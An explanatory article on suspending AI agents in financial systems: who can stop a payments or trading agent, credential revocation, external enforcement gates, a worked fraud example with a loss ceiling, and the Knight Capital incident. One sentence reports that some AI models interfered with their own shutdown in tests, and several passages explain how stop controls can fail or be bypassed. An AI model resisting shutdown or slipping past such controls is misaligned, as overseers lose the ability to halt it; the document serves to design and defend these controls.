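# Remote suspension of AI agents in financial systems

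## What it means to suspend an AI agent in finance

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task through tools, such as a payment interface or a trading platform, without a person approving each step. Suspending an agent means removing its ability to act until someone with authority restores it. This is harder than it sounds in finance because an agent that handles money usually depends on half a dozen companies, and although any of them could stop it, none controls everything it does.

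Suppose a furniture maker lets an agent pay its suppliers. Each morning the agent reads new invoices, matches them against purchase orders, picks a payment date and sends instructions to the company's bank. The furniture maker is the operator, the firm that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The AI model that does the reading and planning comes from a separate company, the model developer, which trains models and usually serves them over the internet. The agent sends the developer a request at every step. The agent's program, with its list of pending jobs, runs on computers rented from a cloud host. The agent logs in to the bank's payment interface with a credential, a digital key from a credential issuer, which may be the bank or a specialist identity service. The bank checks the key, debits the account and passes the payment to a payment network, which carries it to the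 supplier's bank. A trading agent relies on much the same chain, with a broker in place of the bank and an exchange at the end.

Financial firms commonly depend on outside companies for their AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) and found that 63% ran workflows on models from outside developers. About 76% used models from OpenAI, and the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of firms. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found that 62% of firms relied entirely on commercial clouds for their AI, most of them on a single provider.

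Each company in the furniture maker's chain has its own way of stopping the agent, and each stop reaches something different.

| Who stops it | How | What the stop reaches | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Pauses the agent's program | This agent and all its jobs | Payments already with the bank |
| Model developer | Refuses the operator's requests, or withdraws the model | Everything the operator does with that model, or every customer's agents | Scheduled payments; an agent with a second developer's model as backup |
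| Cloud host | Turns off the rented machines | All the operator's software there, possibly including the records of what the agent did | Payments already sent; copies of the agent on other machines |
| Credential issuer | Cancels the key | Whatever that key opens | The agent itself, and any other key it holds |
| Bank or broker | Refuses the agent's instructions, or blocks the account | One channel, or one account with everything in it, wages included | The agent's dealings through other banks or brokers |
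| Payment network or exchange | Bars a member bank or broker | All of that member's customers | Activity on other networks and exchanges |

The company with the widest reach often knows least about the agent. An exchange deals with member firms and may not know that software containing a language model chose a particular order. The bank can see the payments but not the invoices. The operator can see both, but it also has the strongest motive to delay suspending the agent, because suppliers who go unpaid stop delivering. Stopping the activity at one point can also leave it running at another. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez treats this as the central problem with agents.

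### Suspension and its neighbours

The several words for stopping an AI agent imply different things about what still works afterwards and who can restart it, though people use them interchangeably.

A suspension is reversible. For example, the furniture maker's finance director might pause the agent on Friday because two invoices carry the same number, then let it resume on Monday. A shutdown ends the running of the agent, or of the model behind it, whether or not anyone can restart it. It can protect money less well than a suspension, because the agent's key still works at the bank's interface and a second copy of the program could use it to go on making payments. In a revocation, the issuer cancels a credential, such as that key, or a permission. The systems that rely on it then refuse the agent's next request, though the agent may keep running and sending requests. An issuer that is willing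 to grant a new credential later can use revocation to suspend an agent.

Securities markets have two older devices. A kill function cancels a firm's unexecuted orders and blocks new ones, regardless of what produced them, but it does not affect shares the firm has already bought. A circuit breaker pauses trading in one security, or in a whole market, when prices move beyond a set limit. The pause applies to everyone trading there, so a pension fund's human trader has to wait along with the faulty agent, and the agent can resume trading as before when the pause ends.

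When an AI agent is suspended, it usually has in-flight transactions, which are payments or orders it has sent that have not yet settled, executed or been cancelled. Somebody has to decide whether each one should finish. The aim is a safe state, in which the suspended agent leaves money, orders and records in a condition that causes no further harm. What counts as safe depends on the agent's job. For an agent that pays invoices, sending nothing more may be enough for a day or two. But a trading agent that stops halfway through a hedge (a trade meant to offset the risk of another) leaves its operator exposed to the price moves it was hedging against.

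A stop is remote when the person who orders it needs no physical access to the machine running the agent. The command travels over a network, either to the agent's program or to a service the program depends on. Nearly every stop in finance is remote in this sense, since even the operator rents its machines from someone else. Technical and legal distance probably matter more. On the technical side, a pause command that the agent's own software has to obey is weaker than a refusal at the bank, which works whatever the agent does. On the legal side, the finance director can pause the company's agent directly, but a financial supervisor generally has no connection to the agent or to the bank's payment interface and has to order someone else to act.

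### How far agents are in use

The figure of 52% for financial firms adopting agentic AI (the industry's term for systems that work as agents) comes from the Cambridge survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and counted pilots as adoption. Only 23% of firms were scaling up their agents or rebuilding work around them, while the other 29% were still trying them out. The university's own summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "already experimenting", which is more accurate than "adopting". The 23% is a better guide to how many firms use agents in regular work, but it may well be too high for the industry as a whole. Firms volunteered for the survey and graded themselves, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that those keen on AI were more likely to answer.

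CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported a higher figure from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, which found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. But autonomy can mean anything from filing a document unprompted to moving a client's money, so the 93% is poor evidence of how many firms let agents make payments or trades.

For suspension, what agents do matters more than how many firms have one. The Cambridge data on uses cover AI of every kind, not just agents. The most common uses are in the back office, where 79% of firms had at least piloted AI to automate internal processes and 75% to write software. Trading and portfolio tools were at around 40%, and many of those only supply analysis.

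ESMA's survey from the third quarter of 2025 collected 836 uses of AI from 728 firms. Agents made up 17% of these uses, mostly for internal work, and firms described a tenth of the agents, or about 14 systems, as highly autonomous. Only ten uses were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, where firms send orders within fractions of a second. However, the sample underrepresents the places where trading agents would most likely appear. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the firms and the Netherlands only eight, although Amsterdam is home to several of Europe's largest electronic trading houses.

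Evidence from those larger players is similar. *AI in Trading* (2026) draws on discussions between the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), which market firms set up to write their own standards, and its members. It found no fully autonomous trading system in wholesale markets. AI typically supplies one input, such as a forecast of price or volume, to a larger system of ordinary code. Before an order reaches the market, it must pass limits outside the AI on price, size and total position. FMSB's members have an interest in concluding that existing controls are good enough, but the layout they describe still matters for suspension because a firm built this way can block orders at the gateway without touching the model or understanding what went wrong. FMSB concedes that the situation would change if firms put AI inside the control layer.

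Retail trading has moved faster, and by July 2026 at least ten brokers and platform vendors had connected AI agents to live client accounts, according to *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026). eToro lets customers' own agents trade in funded sub-accounts with a fixed budget. Robinhood keeps agents in ring-fenced accounts, and ThinkMarkets offers an agent that can place trades but cannot touch client funds. These limits provide some of the protection of a suspension in advance, because an agent confined to a small sub-account can lose only what is in it. The broker can also close that account without freezing the rest of the customer's money. The count of firms offering a connection does not show how many customers use one or how much they trade.

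The use of agents is less advanced in payments. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central banking forum in June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with people still making the payment. Technology companies, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that last step. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also lists payments by agents as an emerging use, but its headline figure for AI adoption is based on findings from 2024, and regulators are carrying out a new survey. The furniture maker's agent, which pays without asking, is therefore ahead of common practice, though its design is not unusual.

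### When nobody approves each step

Instead of relying on suspension, a firm can have a person approve everything the agent does, which the industry calls having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself but a person can intervene, and with a human out of the loop, it runs alone. Among the 146 companies selling AI to financial firms in the Cambridge survey, half offered products that allowed a human to be on or out of the loop, and 24% offered full autonomy. These figures reflect the most autonomy the products allow, and customers may well choose less.

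Breeden thought it unrealistic to expect a person to sign off everything an agent does, and added that existing regulatory frameworks were not written with autonomous agents in mind. A clerk who has to approve four hundred supplier payments a day will either become the bottleneck that the agent was meant to remove or start approving without reading. People can still approve large or unusual payments in advance. For the rest, a person on the loop intervenes afterwards, and needs a working way to suspend the agent to do so.

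Wholesale trading firms would say they already work this way, with human traders who can step in at any time. That is true of the systems FMSB describes, and it mostly supports Breeden's point, because those traders do not approve each order either and depend on limits and controls that act faster than they can.

When a firm suspends an agent, people have to take over its work. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms and 42% of regulators put the loss of human oversight among the main risks of AI, together with "collective forgetting", where staff lose the ability to run a process by hand. A furniture maker whose accounts clerk left two years ago can suspend its agent in a second and then find that nobody knows how to pay the timber merchant. Firms in that position will be slow to suspend an agent, even when the control for doing so works.

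### Four questions for any power to suspend

Powers to suspend an AI agent differ in what they can stop, who may use them, what evidence justifies their use, and how a suspension is reviewed and ended. This list adapts the framework in Perez, with more weight on review and ending. To illustrate each item, suppose a fraudster has emailed the furniture maker invoices with altered bank details, and the agent has paid three of them.

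The bank could block payments to the fraudster's account, refuse every request made with the agent's key, or freeze the furniture maker's account. Blocking payments to the fraudster lets honest suppliers still get paid, but the agent could be deceived by another false invoice. Freezing the furniture maker's account stops the fraud but also stops payroll.

A suspension authority is the legal or contractual power to order or carry out a suspension. Several companies in the chain may be able to stop the agent without having this authority, or may have it only over their own customer. For example, the model developer's terms of service might let it cut off a customer who misuses the model, but would be unlikely to require it to intervene when a customer's agent is being deceived.

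A suspension also needs a trigger, the event or evidence that permits or requires it. A fixed limit, such as more than £50,000 to new payees within an hour, can work automatically and in time to stop a fraud, but it can also halt the agent over legitimate payments, such as those to a new timber supplier. A trigger that calls for judgement makes fewer such mistakes but takes longer, which gives a fraudster more time to empty the account.

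Finally, someone has to decide when the agent may restart and what proof is needed first. The operator may also want to contest the suspension or recover the late fees it caused. If the rules don't cover these matters, a suspension that everyone intended to be temporary can drag on because no one is willing to authorize the restart.

No country is known to have a legal regime for suspending AI agents across finance. Rules on algorithmic trading apply to agents because they apply to automated orders in general. Banks rely on account contracts and fraud controls. Most of the emergency powers now before legislators cover AI systems in general rather than finance specifically. Supervisors differ on whether new powers are needed. Chmiel reports that a July 2026 review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority relies on the existing rulebook, while the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, asks in *AI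 in Capital Markets* whether authorities need additional powers to act if interacting models disrupt trading. Breeden has gone further and suggested research into a stop for the whole market.

A power to suspend may therefore be in force today, exist only as a draft, or come from a rule written for another purpose. For example, banks use their right to hold suspicious payments every day, but that right is meant to stop theft and offers little help with an agent that repeatedly makes mistakes that involve no fraud.

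## The technical steps: suspending a payments agent

Suspending a payments agent safely takes eight steps. People or systems detect a problem, check that the order to stop is genuine, revoke the agent's credential, block its payments at the bank, deal with in-flight transactions, save the records, reconcile the accounts and restart the agent. The furniture maker is again the example, with invented figures. On Monday afternoon a fraudster breaks into the company's supplier list and replaces the bank details. That evening the agent schedules eight payments with the bank for Tuesday afternoon, worth £12,000 in all. At nine on Tuesday morning it starts on the remaining invoices, sending two instant payments a minute, averaging £1,500 each, to accounts the fraudster controls.

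### What has to be in place beforehand

The agent needs its own identity. If it logs in to the bank with the finance director's password, or with a key shared with the payroll software, nobody can cut off its access without also cutting off the director or payroll. The company also needs an inventory that lists each agent, the person responsible for it, its keys, and the tools and other agents it can use. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article in the capital-markets trade press, also calls for maps of which systems depend on which. Without these maps, people may have to choose between leaving a faulty system running and switching off unrelated services.

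Many firms probably lack these basics. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, report that 88% of the finance professionals they surveyed had no operational governance framework for agents, but this is weak evidence because it comes from an informal LinkedIn poll with self-selected respondents. Their stronger evidence comes from regulatory filings, in which 24 of the 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy. However, a firm without such a policy can still keep a good inventory.

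The agent's credential should carry few permissions and expire soon. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) proposes a short-lived token with limited permissions and a digital fingerprint of the human instruction that started the task, which would help an investigator link a payment to that instruction. A separate draft at the IETF, which sets many internet technical standards, withholds the underlying access token from the agent so that the agent cannot leak it. Both drafts are proposals by individuals, not adopted standards, and Yakung's was due to expire in September 2026. Card networks have their own tokens for agents.

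The company then needs an enforcement point outside the agent, a gate that every payment must pass through and that can refuse any payment. The bank's payment interface is the natural place for it. A gateway that the company runs in front of the bank also works if the agent has no other route to the bank. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the built-in stop controls of six agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) did not reliably stop actions, and argued for a gate outside the agent. Some AI models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so enforcement must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

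Suspension orders need their own channel. If the finance director can reach the agent only through the window where it takes its instructions, a fraudster who controls the agent's machine can block the order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware version, NVIDIA's Sentry design, which monitors agents from a processor separate from the machine they run on. NVIDIA states that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Quarantine would contain the agent but would not affect payments already at the bank.

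### The alarm and the order to stop

By 9:10 the agent has sent twenty payments to accounts the company has never paid before, which triggers an alarm at the bank. If the bank's rule had instead been a limit of £50,000 to new payees within an hour, the alarm would not have gone off until about 9:17.

A rule like this will miss an agent whose decisions slowly get worse while each payment looks ordinary. Aldridge and Krawciw propose two further alarms. One tracks a statistical relation between a system's decisions and their costs, and goes off when the relation moves away from the level the firm measured when it approved the system. The other is a kill switch triggered by signals of confidence inside the model, because the confidence a model reports may be wrong. The worked examples of the first alarm use synthetic data. They show that a firm can compute it, but not how often it would catch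 a real fault or stop an agent that is working properly. An operator that rents its model over the internet and cannot see inside it may be unable to use the second alarm.

The clerk who sees the alarm then needs five minutes to reach the finance director, who orders the suspension at 9:15. *Operational resilience group publishes guidance for firms using frontier AI systems* (Simmonds, 2026) summarises UK guidance that encourages firms to explore automating their initial response and containment. Here, the bank could automatically hold payments to new accounts at 9:10 and leave the wider suspension to the director. A false alarm would then delay a few payments but not the wages.

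The bank also has to check that the order comes from the company. The two can register in advance the people who may suspend the agent, with a digital signing key for each. The director's signed order names the agent, the action and the time, and the bank's software can verify it at once. Without that arrangement, someone at the bank will have to call the company back while the agent keeps making payments.

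### Revocation and the block at the bank

Once the order arrives, the credential issuer marks the agent's key as revoked. This doesn't change the key's signature or expiry date, so a bank that checks only those will still accept it. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may act for whom, therefore requires either a live check of the key's status or a signed status report no older than an agreed limit. The bank repeats this check at events such as the start of a payment, because a check made only at login would miss a later revocation.

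Revocation also does not stop actions the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then revokes the agent's key and correctly confirms that the task is cancelled and the agent's program has exited, but another program can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction. The eight payments that the furniture maker's agent submitted on Monday evening may also still go through, because the bank accepted them while the key was valid and may not check it again before sending them.

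Zhu and Wang's remedy combines a cut at the issuer with a fence at every system that can carry out an action. In simplified form, each permission carries a generation number. The issuer closes generation 7 and grants no more permissions under it. Once its fence is up, the bank refuses any payment that relies on generation 7, whichever program sends it. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a late action went through in both runs that used cancellation alone and in the run that used the cut without a fence. With both the cut and the fence in place, the system rejected the late action, even after a restart and when a second copy of the program was working from out-of-date information. The tests involved no real bank or other provider, so they support the logic of the design more than its performance in practice.

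After an operator suspends an agent, either it has stopped, it has not, or nobody can tell. Zhu and Wang insist on keeping the third result separate from the other two. If a provider offers no way to query, block or time out its pending work, the result remains "cannot tell" however long the operator waits. A finance director who sees no new payments for three minutes has little evidence that the agent has stopped, because the next batch may be due in the fourth minute.

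### Pushed revocation, or permission that lapses

The bank can learn of the revocation in two ways. The issuer can send a message to every system that accepts the key. Or it can issue keys that expire quickly, so that the agent has to keep requesting new ones, and then refuse the next request.

Pushing the message to recipients is faster, provided it arrives. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards group, has a protocol for this called the Shared Signals Framework, which lets companies tell one another about security events in close to real time. Parakhin (2026) warns in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that one offline recipient can make the whole process hang or leave the old permission in force.

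Expiry needs no message because the key stops working by itself, but keys must be renewed constantly. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives five minutes as a possible lifetime and notes that renewals and live checks of a key's status both slow transactions down. If the recipient checks a key entirely offline, revoking it before it expires is extremely hard or impossible.

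Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, compares how many unauthorised operations an agent can carry out after revocation under three methods. With pushed revocation, the maximum is the agent's speed multiplied by the network delay. With expiry, it is the agent's speed multiplied by the key's lifetime. With a key that works for a fixed number of uses, the maximum is that number, however fast the agent works. In a simulation of an agent making 100 requests per time step, a push that took five steps let through 500 requests, a 60-step lifetime let through 6,000, and a limit of 50 uses let through 50. These results match the formulas exactly, as expected for an agent that works at a constant speed.

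A second simulation, of a compromised payments agent in a group of ten slower agents with three levels of delegation, produced much smaller differences between the methods. Pushed revocation let through about 15 operations on average, compared with 30 for expiry and 32 for a budget of 60 uses per key. The expiry figure is low because the revocation came at step 100, only 20 steps before the keys expired. Far more operations would have gone through if it had come earlier in the keys' lifetime. Parakhin recommends pushed revocation for financial operations, even though the paper mainly argues for limits on use.

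Operators can combine the methods. Blycha and colleagues do so in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a proposed system that registers each agent to a legally responsible person. A revocation goes out immediately to a software gate at each counterparty, such as the furniture maker's bank. A counterparty that misses the message can keep accepting the agent's credential only until it expires. The detailed technical specification is still to come, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions.

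### When the gate loses contact

If the bank's link to the credential issuer goes down, the bank cannot tell whether the agent's key is still valid. It can refuse the agent's payments until the link returns (failing closed) or keep accepting them (failing open).

For a payments agent, failing closed is usually the better choice. A late payment to the timber merchant costs less than a payment to a fraudster, and staff can pay urgent bills by hand. If the gate fails open, a fraudster who cuts the link can keep a revoked agent paying until the link is restored.

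Failing closed also has a weakness, because anyone who can cut the link can stop a company's payments. If thousands of companies' agents depended on one identity service and every bank failed closed, an outage of that service would halt them all at once. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper that sets no policy or guidance, warns that a varied set of suppliers can hide reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services.

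A bank could also take a middle course and, for, say, ten minutes, rely on the last status it received while accepting only small payments to suppliers the company has paid before. *Provable Authority* allows this because it lets the maximum age of a status report vary with the risk of the transaction.

### Reaching the sub-agents

The furniture maker's agent has one sub-agent read invoices and another send payments. It also lets a haulage company's agent book and pay for deliveries on the furniture maker's behalf. Each sub-agent uses a derived credential, which the main agent creates from its own. In Yakung's draft, a derived credential is narrower than its parent, cannot outlive it and records how many steps it is from the original.

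If the finance director revokes only the main agent's key, keys derived from it may keep working. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", particularly where services check tokens offline and an agent has already passed them on. The simplest solution is for the bank to trace each credential back through its parents and refuse it if any of them is no longer valid, though this adds lookups to every payment. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that a sub-agent's credential should stay valid only while its parent regularly sends proof that it is running, which a service can check without a network call. This works well when the parent has crashed or been switched off. A parent still running under a fraudster's influence might keep sending the proof, so whoever suspends it would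 have to block that signal too.

In Blycha and colleagues' design, revoking the main agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, so sub-agents don't need separate instructions. An unregistered copy of the agent has no derived credential, so participating counterparties reject it. But a counterparty that has not yet received notice of the revocation may still accept a copy that presents the main agent's own revoked credential, until that credential expires. A bank outside the system would not make these checks.

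Revocation can also stop legitimate work. If the haulage company's agent also works for a hotel chain, shutting it down would strand the hotel's deliveries. *VERA* (2026), a method for revoking permissions across companies, therefore removes the link between two agents instead of shutting the agents down. An agent stays active until it has no valid source of authority left, and then it must stop, even if it belongs to a different company. Zhu and Wang also guard against the haulage agent continuing to pay for the furniture maker's lorries under the hotel's permission. Any job that continues must switch explicitly to a permission that covers it, and the switch produces a receipt.

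These steps work only if somebody can tell which agent created which. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) sets out what a record needs, including identifiers for the agent and its issuer, a reference to its parent and an expiry time. If the parent belongs to another company, that company must also consent to the link. Otherwise a thief who stole the haulage agent's key could use it to fake a link to the furniture maker.

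### Payments already under way

At 9:15 the agent's payments are in several different places, and what people can still do depends on where each one is.

| Where the payment is | What people can still do |
|---|---|
| In the agent's own queue | Freeze the queue |
| Lodged with the bank for later, like the eight from Monday | Tell the bank to withdraw it before it goes out |
| Sent, but with no confirmation yet | Ask the bank what happened, and send nothing again until it answers |
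| Settled | Ask the receiving bank to return the money, or pursue the recipient |

If staff assume that an unconfirmed payment failed and send it again, the company may pay twice, but if they assume it succeeded, a supplier may go unpaid. A unique reference on each payment lets the bank recognise a second attempt as a duplicate.

Suspending an agent stops only later payments, and instant payments already sent are hard to recover. When a bank collects payments and sends them in a batch overnight, the company has hours to withdraw one. An instant payment typically reaches the recipient's account within seconds, and the sender cannot cancel it after that. By 9:15 the furniture maker's agent has sent thirty payments, worth £45,000, and almost all of them have settled. Its bank can ask the receiving banks to return the money, but a fraudster may well have moved it by then. Zhu and Wang's protocol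 also separates suspension from reversal. It treats an action that a provider accepted before its fence took effect as a historical fact, and reversing that action is a separate task that needs its own authorisation.

Cancelling everything pending is not always safe. Suppose the agent has bought euros to pay an Italian hinge maker but has not yet sent them. Stopping there would leave the company with euros it does not want and the supplier unpaid, so a person might confirm the hinge maker's bank details by telephone and let the payment finish. Under the guidance that Simmonds summarises, firms should design agents to "fail safely". For this agent, a safe state would mean that no new payments go out, the queue stays frozen but readable, and a named person decides on each pending item. Wages should run through a separate key so that they continue during the suspension.

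### A ceiling on the loss

How much the company can lose depends on how fast the agent pays and how long it takes to stop:

loss ≤ payment rate × average value × (time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate) + in-flight value

The time to propagate runs from the suspension order until the bank refuses the agent's payments. In-flight value is the total value of payments that the agent lodged earlier and that will still go out unless somebody withdraws them. The formula assumes that every payment is wrong and that nobody recovers any money. It holds only if the rate and average value are those of the faulty period. An agent may speed up when it goes wrong, so a firm planning ahead should use the highest rate and average value its bank would allow.

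The furniture maker's agent pays out £3,000 a minute. Detection takes ten minutes and the decision five, and £12,000 is waiting at the bank. If the bank learns of the revocation only when the agent's credential expires, and the agent renewed a 15-minute credential just before the order, the ceiling is £3,000 × 30 + £12,000, or £102,000. The table shows the effect of changing the credential's lifetime, pushing the revocation, or having the bank refuse to send more than £20,000 in any hour to accounts the company has not paid before. All the figures are illustrative.

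| Design | Minutes until the bank refuses | Most the company can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute credential | 75 | £237,000 |
| 15-minute credential | 30 | £102,000 |
| 5-minute credential | 20 | £72,000 |
| Pushed revocation that arrives in six seconds | 15.1 | £57,300 |
| 15-minute credential with the £20,000 cap | 30 | £32,000 |

Shortening the credential's lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the loss by £165,000. Going from five minutes to an almost instant push saves only another £14,700, because most of the remaining loss happens before anyone gives the order. The spending cap reduces the loss more than any change to the credential because it works before anyone has noticed a problem. At ten times the payment rate, the ceiling for the 15-minute credential would rise to £912,000 without the cap but stay at £32,000 with it.

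The cap would interfere with legitimate payments on a morning when the company takes on several new suppliers, and a patient fraudster could stay under it for days. The bank has to count all the sub-agents' payments together. If each had its own £20,000 allowance, three of them could lose £60,000 in an hour.

A limit on the number of uses is weaker than a spending cap. A credential good for 20 payments would let the agent send at most 20 after the revocation, worth about £30,000 at the average value. But until the revocation, the issuer renews the credential whenever it runs out, so the limit would not prevent the loss of £45,000 by 9:15. Parakhin's ceilings all count from the moment of revocation and leave out the time it takes to detect the problem and decide what to do. Parakhin also acknowledges that they limit the number of operations and not the harm each one does, so an attacker with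 20 payments left could choose the 20 largest invoices.

### Records, reconciliation and restart

Before anyone shuts down the agent's rented machines, the company should copy what is on them. It needs the documents the agent read, its requests to the model, its instructions to the bank, the bank's replies and the version of the model in use. Without the altered supplier list and a record of when it changed, nobody could tell whether the agent misread correct data or followed incorrect data, which require different repairs.

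The record should also include when the agent's legal authority ended and when it actually stopped. Blycha and colleagues propose logging both times so that people can measure the gap, which can matter in court. At common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a supplier who deals with it in good faith without knowing that its authority has ended. Their design also lets contracts set notice periods that must pass before a revocation takes effect. That may suit a dispute over the quality of an agent's work, but during a fraud the company would want a block at the bank that takes effect without a notice period.

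Reconciliation means matching the bank's list of payments against the company's own accounts and what its suppliers say they received. The agent's records are not enough, since they show thirty suppliers as paid when the money went to someone else. Staff also have to record any bills they paid by hand during the suspension. The Dubai paper includes completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes in what it calls trusted recovery, which means restoring critical operations with confidence in the identities, systems, data and transaction records behind them. By that standard, an agent that is running again but still using the altered supplier list has not recovered.

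The order of the restart matters too. The company first restores the supplier list from a clean copy and clears the old queue. Otherwise the agent might resume the old queue and pay the timber merchant for an invoice that a clerk settled on Wednesday. The issuer then grants a new credential and keeps the old one disabled. NVIDIA's OpenShell, software that confines agents to a restricted environment, similarly issues fresh credentials at each restart, according to Blycha and colleagues. For the first few days, the bank could set a low payment limit for the agent, with a person checking every payment to a new account.

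### Securing the switch itself

An attacker who can forge orders can stop a company paying its suppliers by suspending its agent, or undo a suspension in the middle of a fraud. Signing the orders makes forgery difficult, but an attacker could still record a genuine order and resend it later. Each order therefore needs a unique number and an expiry time, so that the bank will refuse it if it is sent again. The signing keys should be stored where the agent and its machines cannot access them.

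Requiring two people to approve an order protects against a stolen key or a disgruntled employee, but it takes time. The agent is losing £3,000 a minute and a mistaken suspension can be reversed, so one authorised person should be able to suspend it. Restarting it could require two people, as could stopping every agent in the company. Blycha and colleagues describe dual-approval software in which two separately run gates must each permit an act before it goes ahead. Their example is a weapons system that needs both a commander and a legal officer to agree, but the same mechanism could control the restart of a payments agent.

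The company also has to practise suspending the agent. A drill might reveal that the only person with a signing key has left the company, or that a sub-agent is missing from the inventory. The company can also use the drill to measure how long detection, decision and propagation take, instead of guessing those times in the loss formula. The Dubai Financial Services Authority paper calls for testing both continuity and recovery, so a drill should include the restart as well as the block. Practising on the live system with very small payments tests more than a tabletop discussion, though it interrupts real work.

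Finally, the records of a suspension should be tamper-evident, because the operator may be tempted to show that it acted sooner than it did. A common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing one entry then breaks every later link, unless all the later fingerprints are recalculated too. Zhu and Wang tested this case by altering 44 records and recalculating the fingerprints so that each chain looked intact. Their checking program rejected all 44 because it also checked whether the rules allowed the recorded events to happen in that order. It would be less likely to catch a false but plausible change, such as backdating an order from 9:15 to 9:11, so the bank also needs its own copy of the log, made at the time.

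## Knight Capital and the US rule on market access

US share trading already has a gate like the one a payments agent needs at its bank. Since July 2011, a broker with access to an exchange has had to check each order before passing it on and reject any that breaks preset limits. The rule predates AI agents, but it covers every order, whatever software produced it. The rule's best-known failure occurred about a year later at Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

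### Forty-five minutes in August 2012

Knight's order router, SMARS, took in large "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for the 1 August start of a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, Knight intended its new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.

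Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to detect when to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 a.m.

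Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million executions from 212 customer orders, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, and some got worse.

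The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace, they would have exceeded it in under a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

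### Why the repair made things worse

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which was a reasonable guess because the trouble had begun on the code's first day of real use. But the new code had kept the flag from triggering Power Peg on those servers. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, so without the new code the seven servers ran Power Peg, as the eighth had.

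Going back to an earlier version of the software helps only if the people doing it have understood the fault. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have worked without any diagnosis. It would also have interrupted a lot of legitimate trading, because SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and most of its servers were at first serving customers properly. An engineer with no instructions might well hesitate to do that. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

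The operator of an AI agent could easily make the same mistake. If the agent starts placing strange trades, the operator may switch it to an earlier model or rewrite its instructions while it keeps trading. Either change could make the trades worse if the cause is, for example, a corrupted price feed that the newer model had been handling better. Blocking the orders before investigating is usually safer. The exception is an agent halfway through a hedge, where someone may need to complete the second trade by hand. If Knight had disconnected after five minutes, it would still have had unwanted shares to get rid of, but probably far fewer.

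### What the rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. At the time, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's exchange identifier and send orders straight to the exchange without the broker checking them first. The industry called this "naked" access. The SEC's release adopting the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

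The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that look like errors in price or size or seem to be duplicates. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of every trade.

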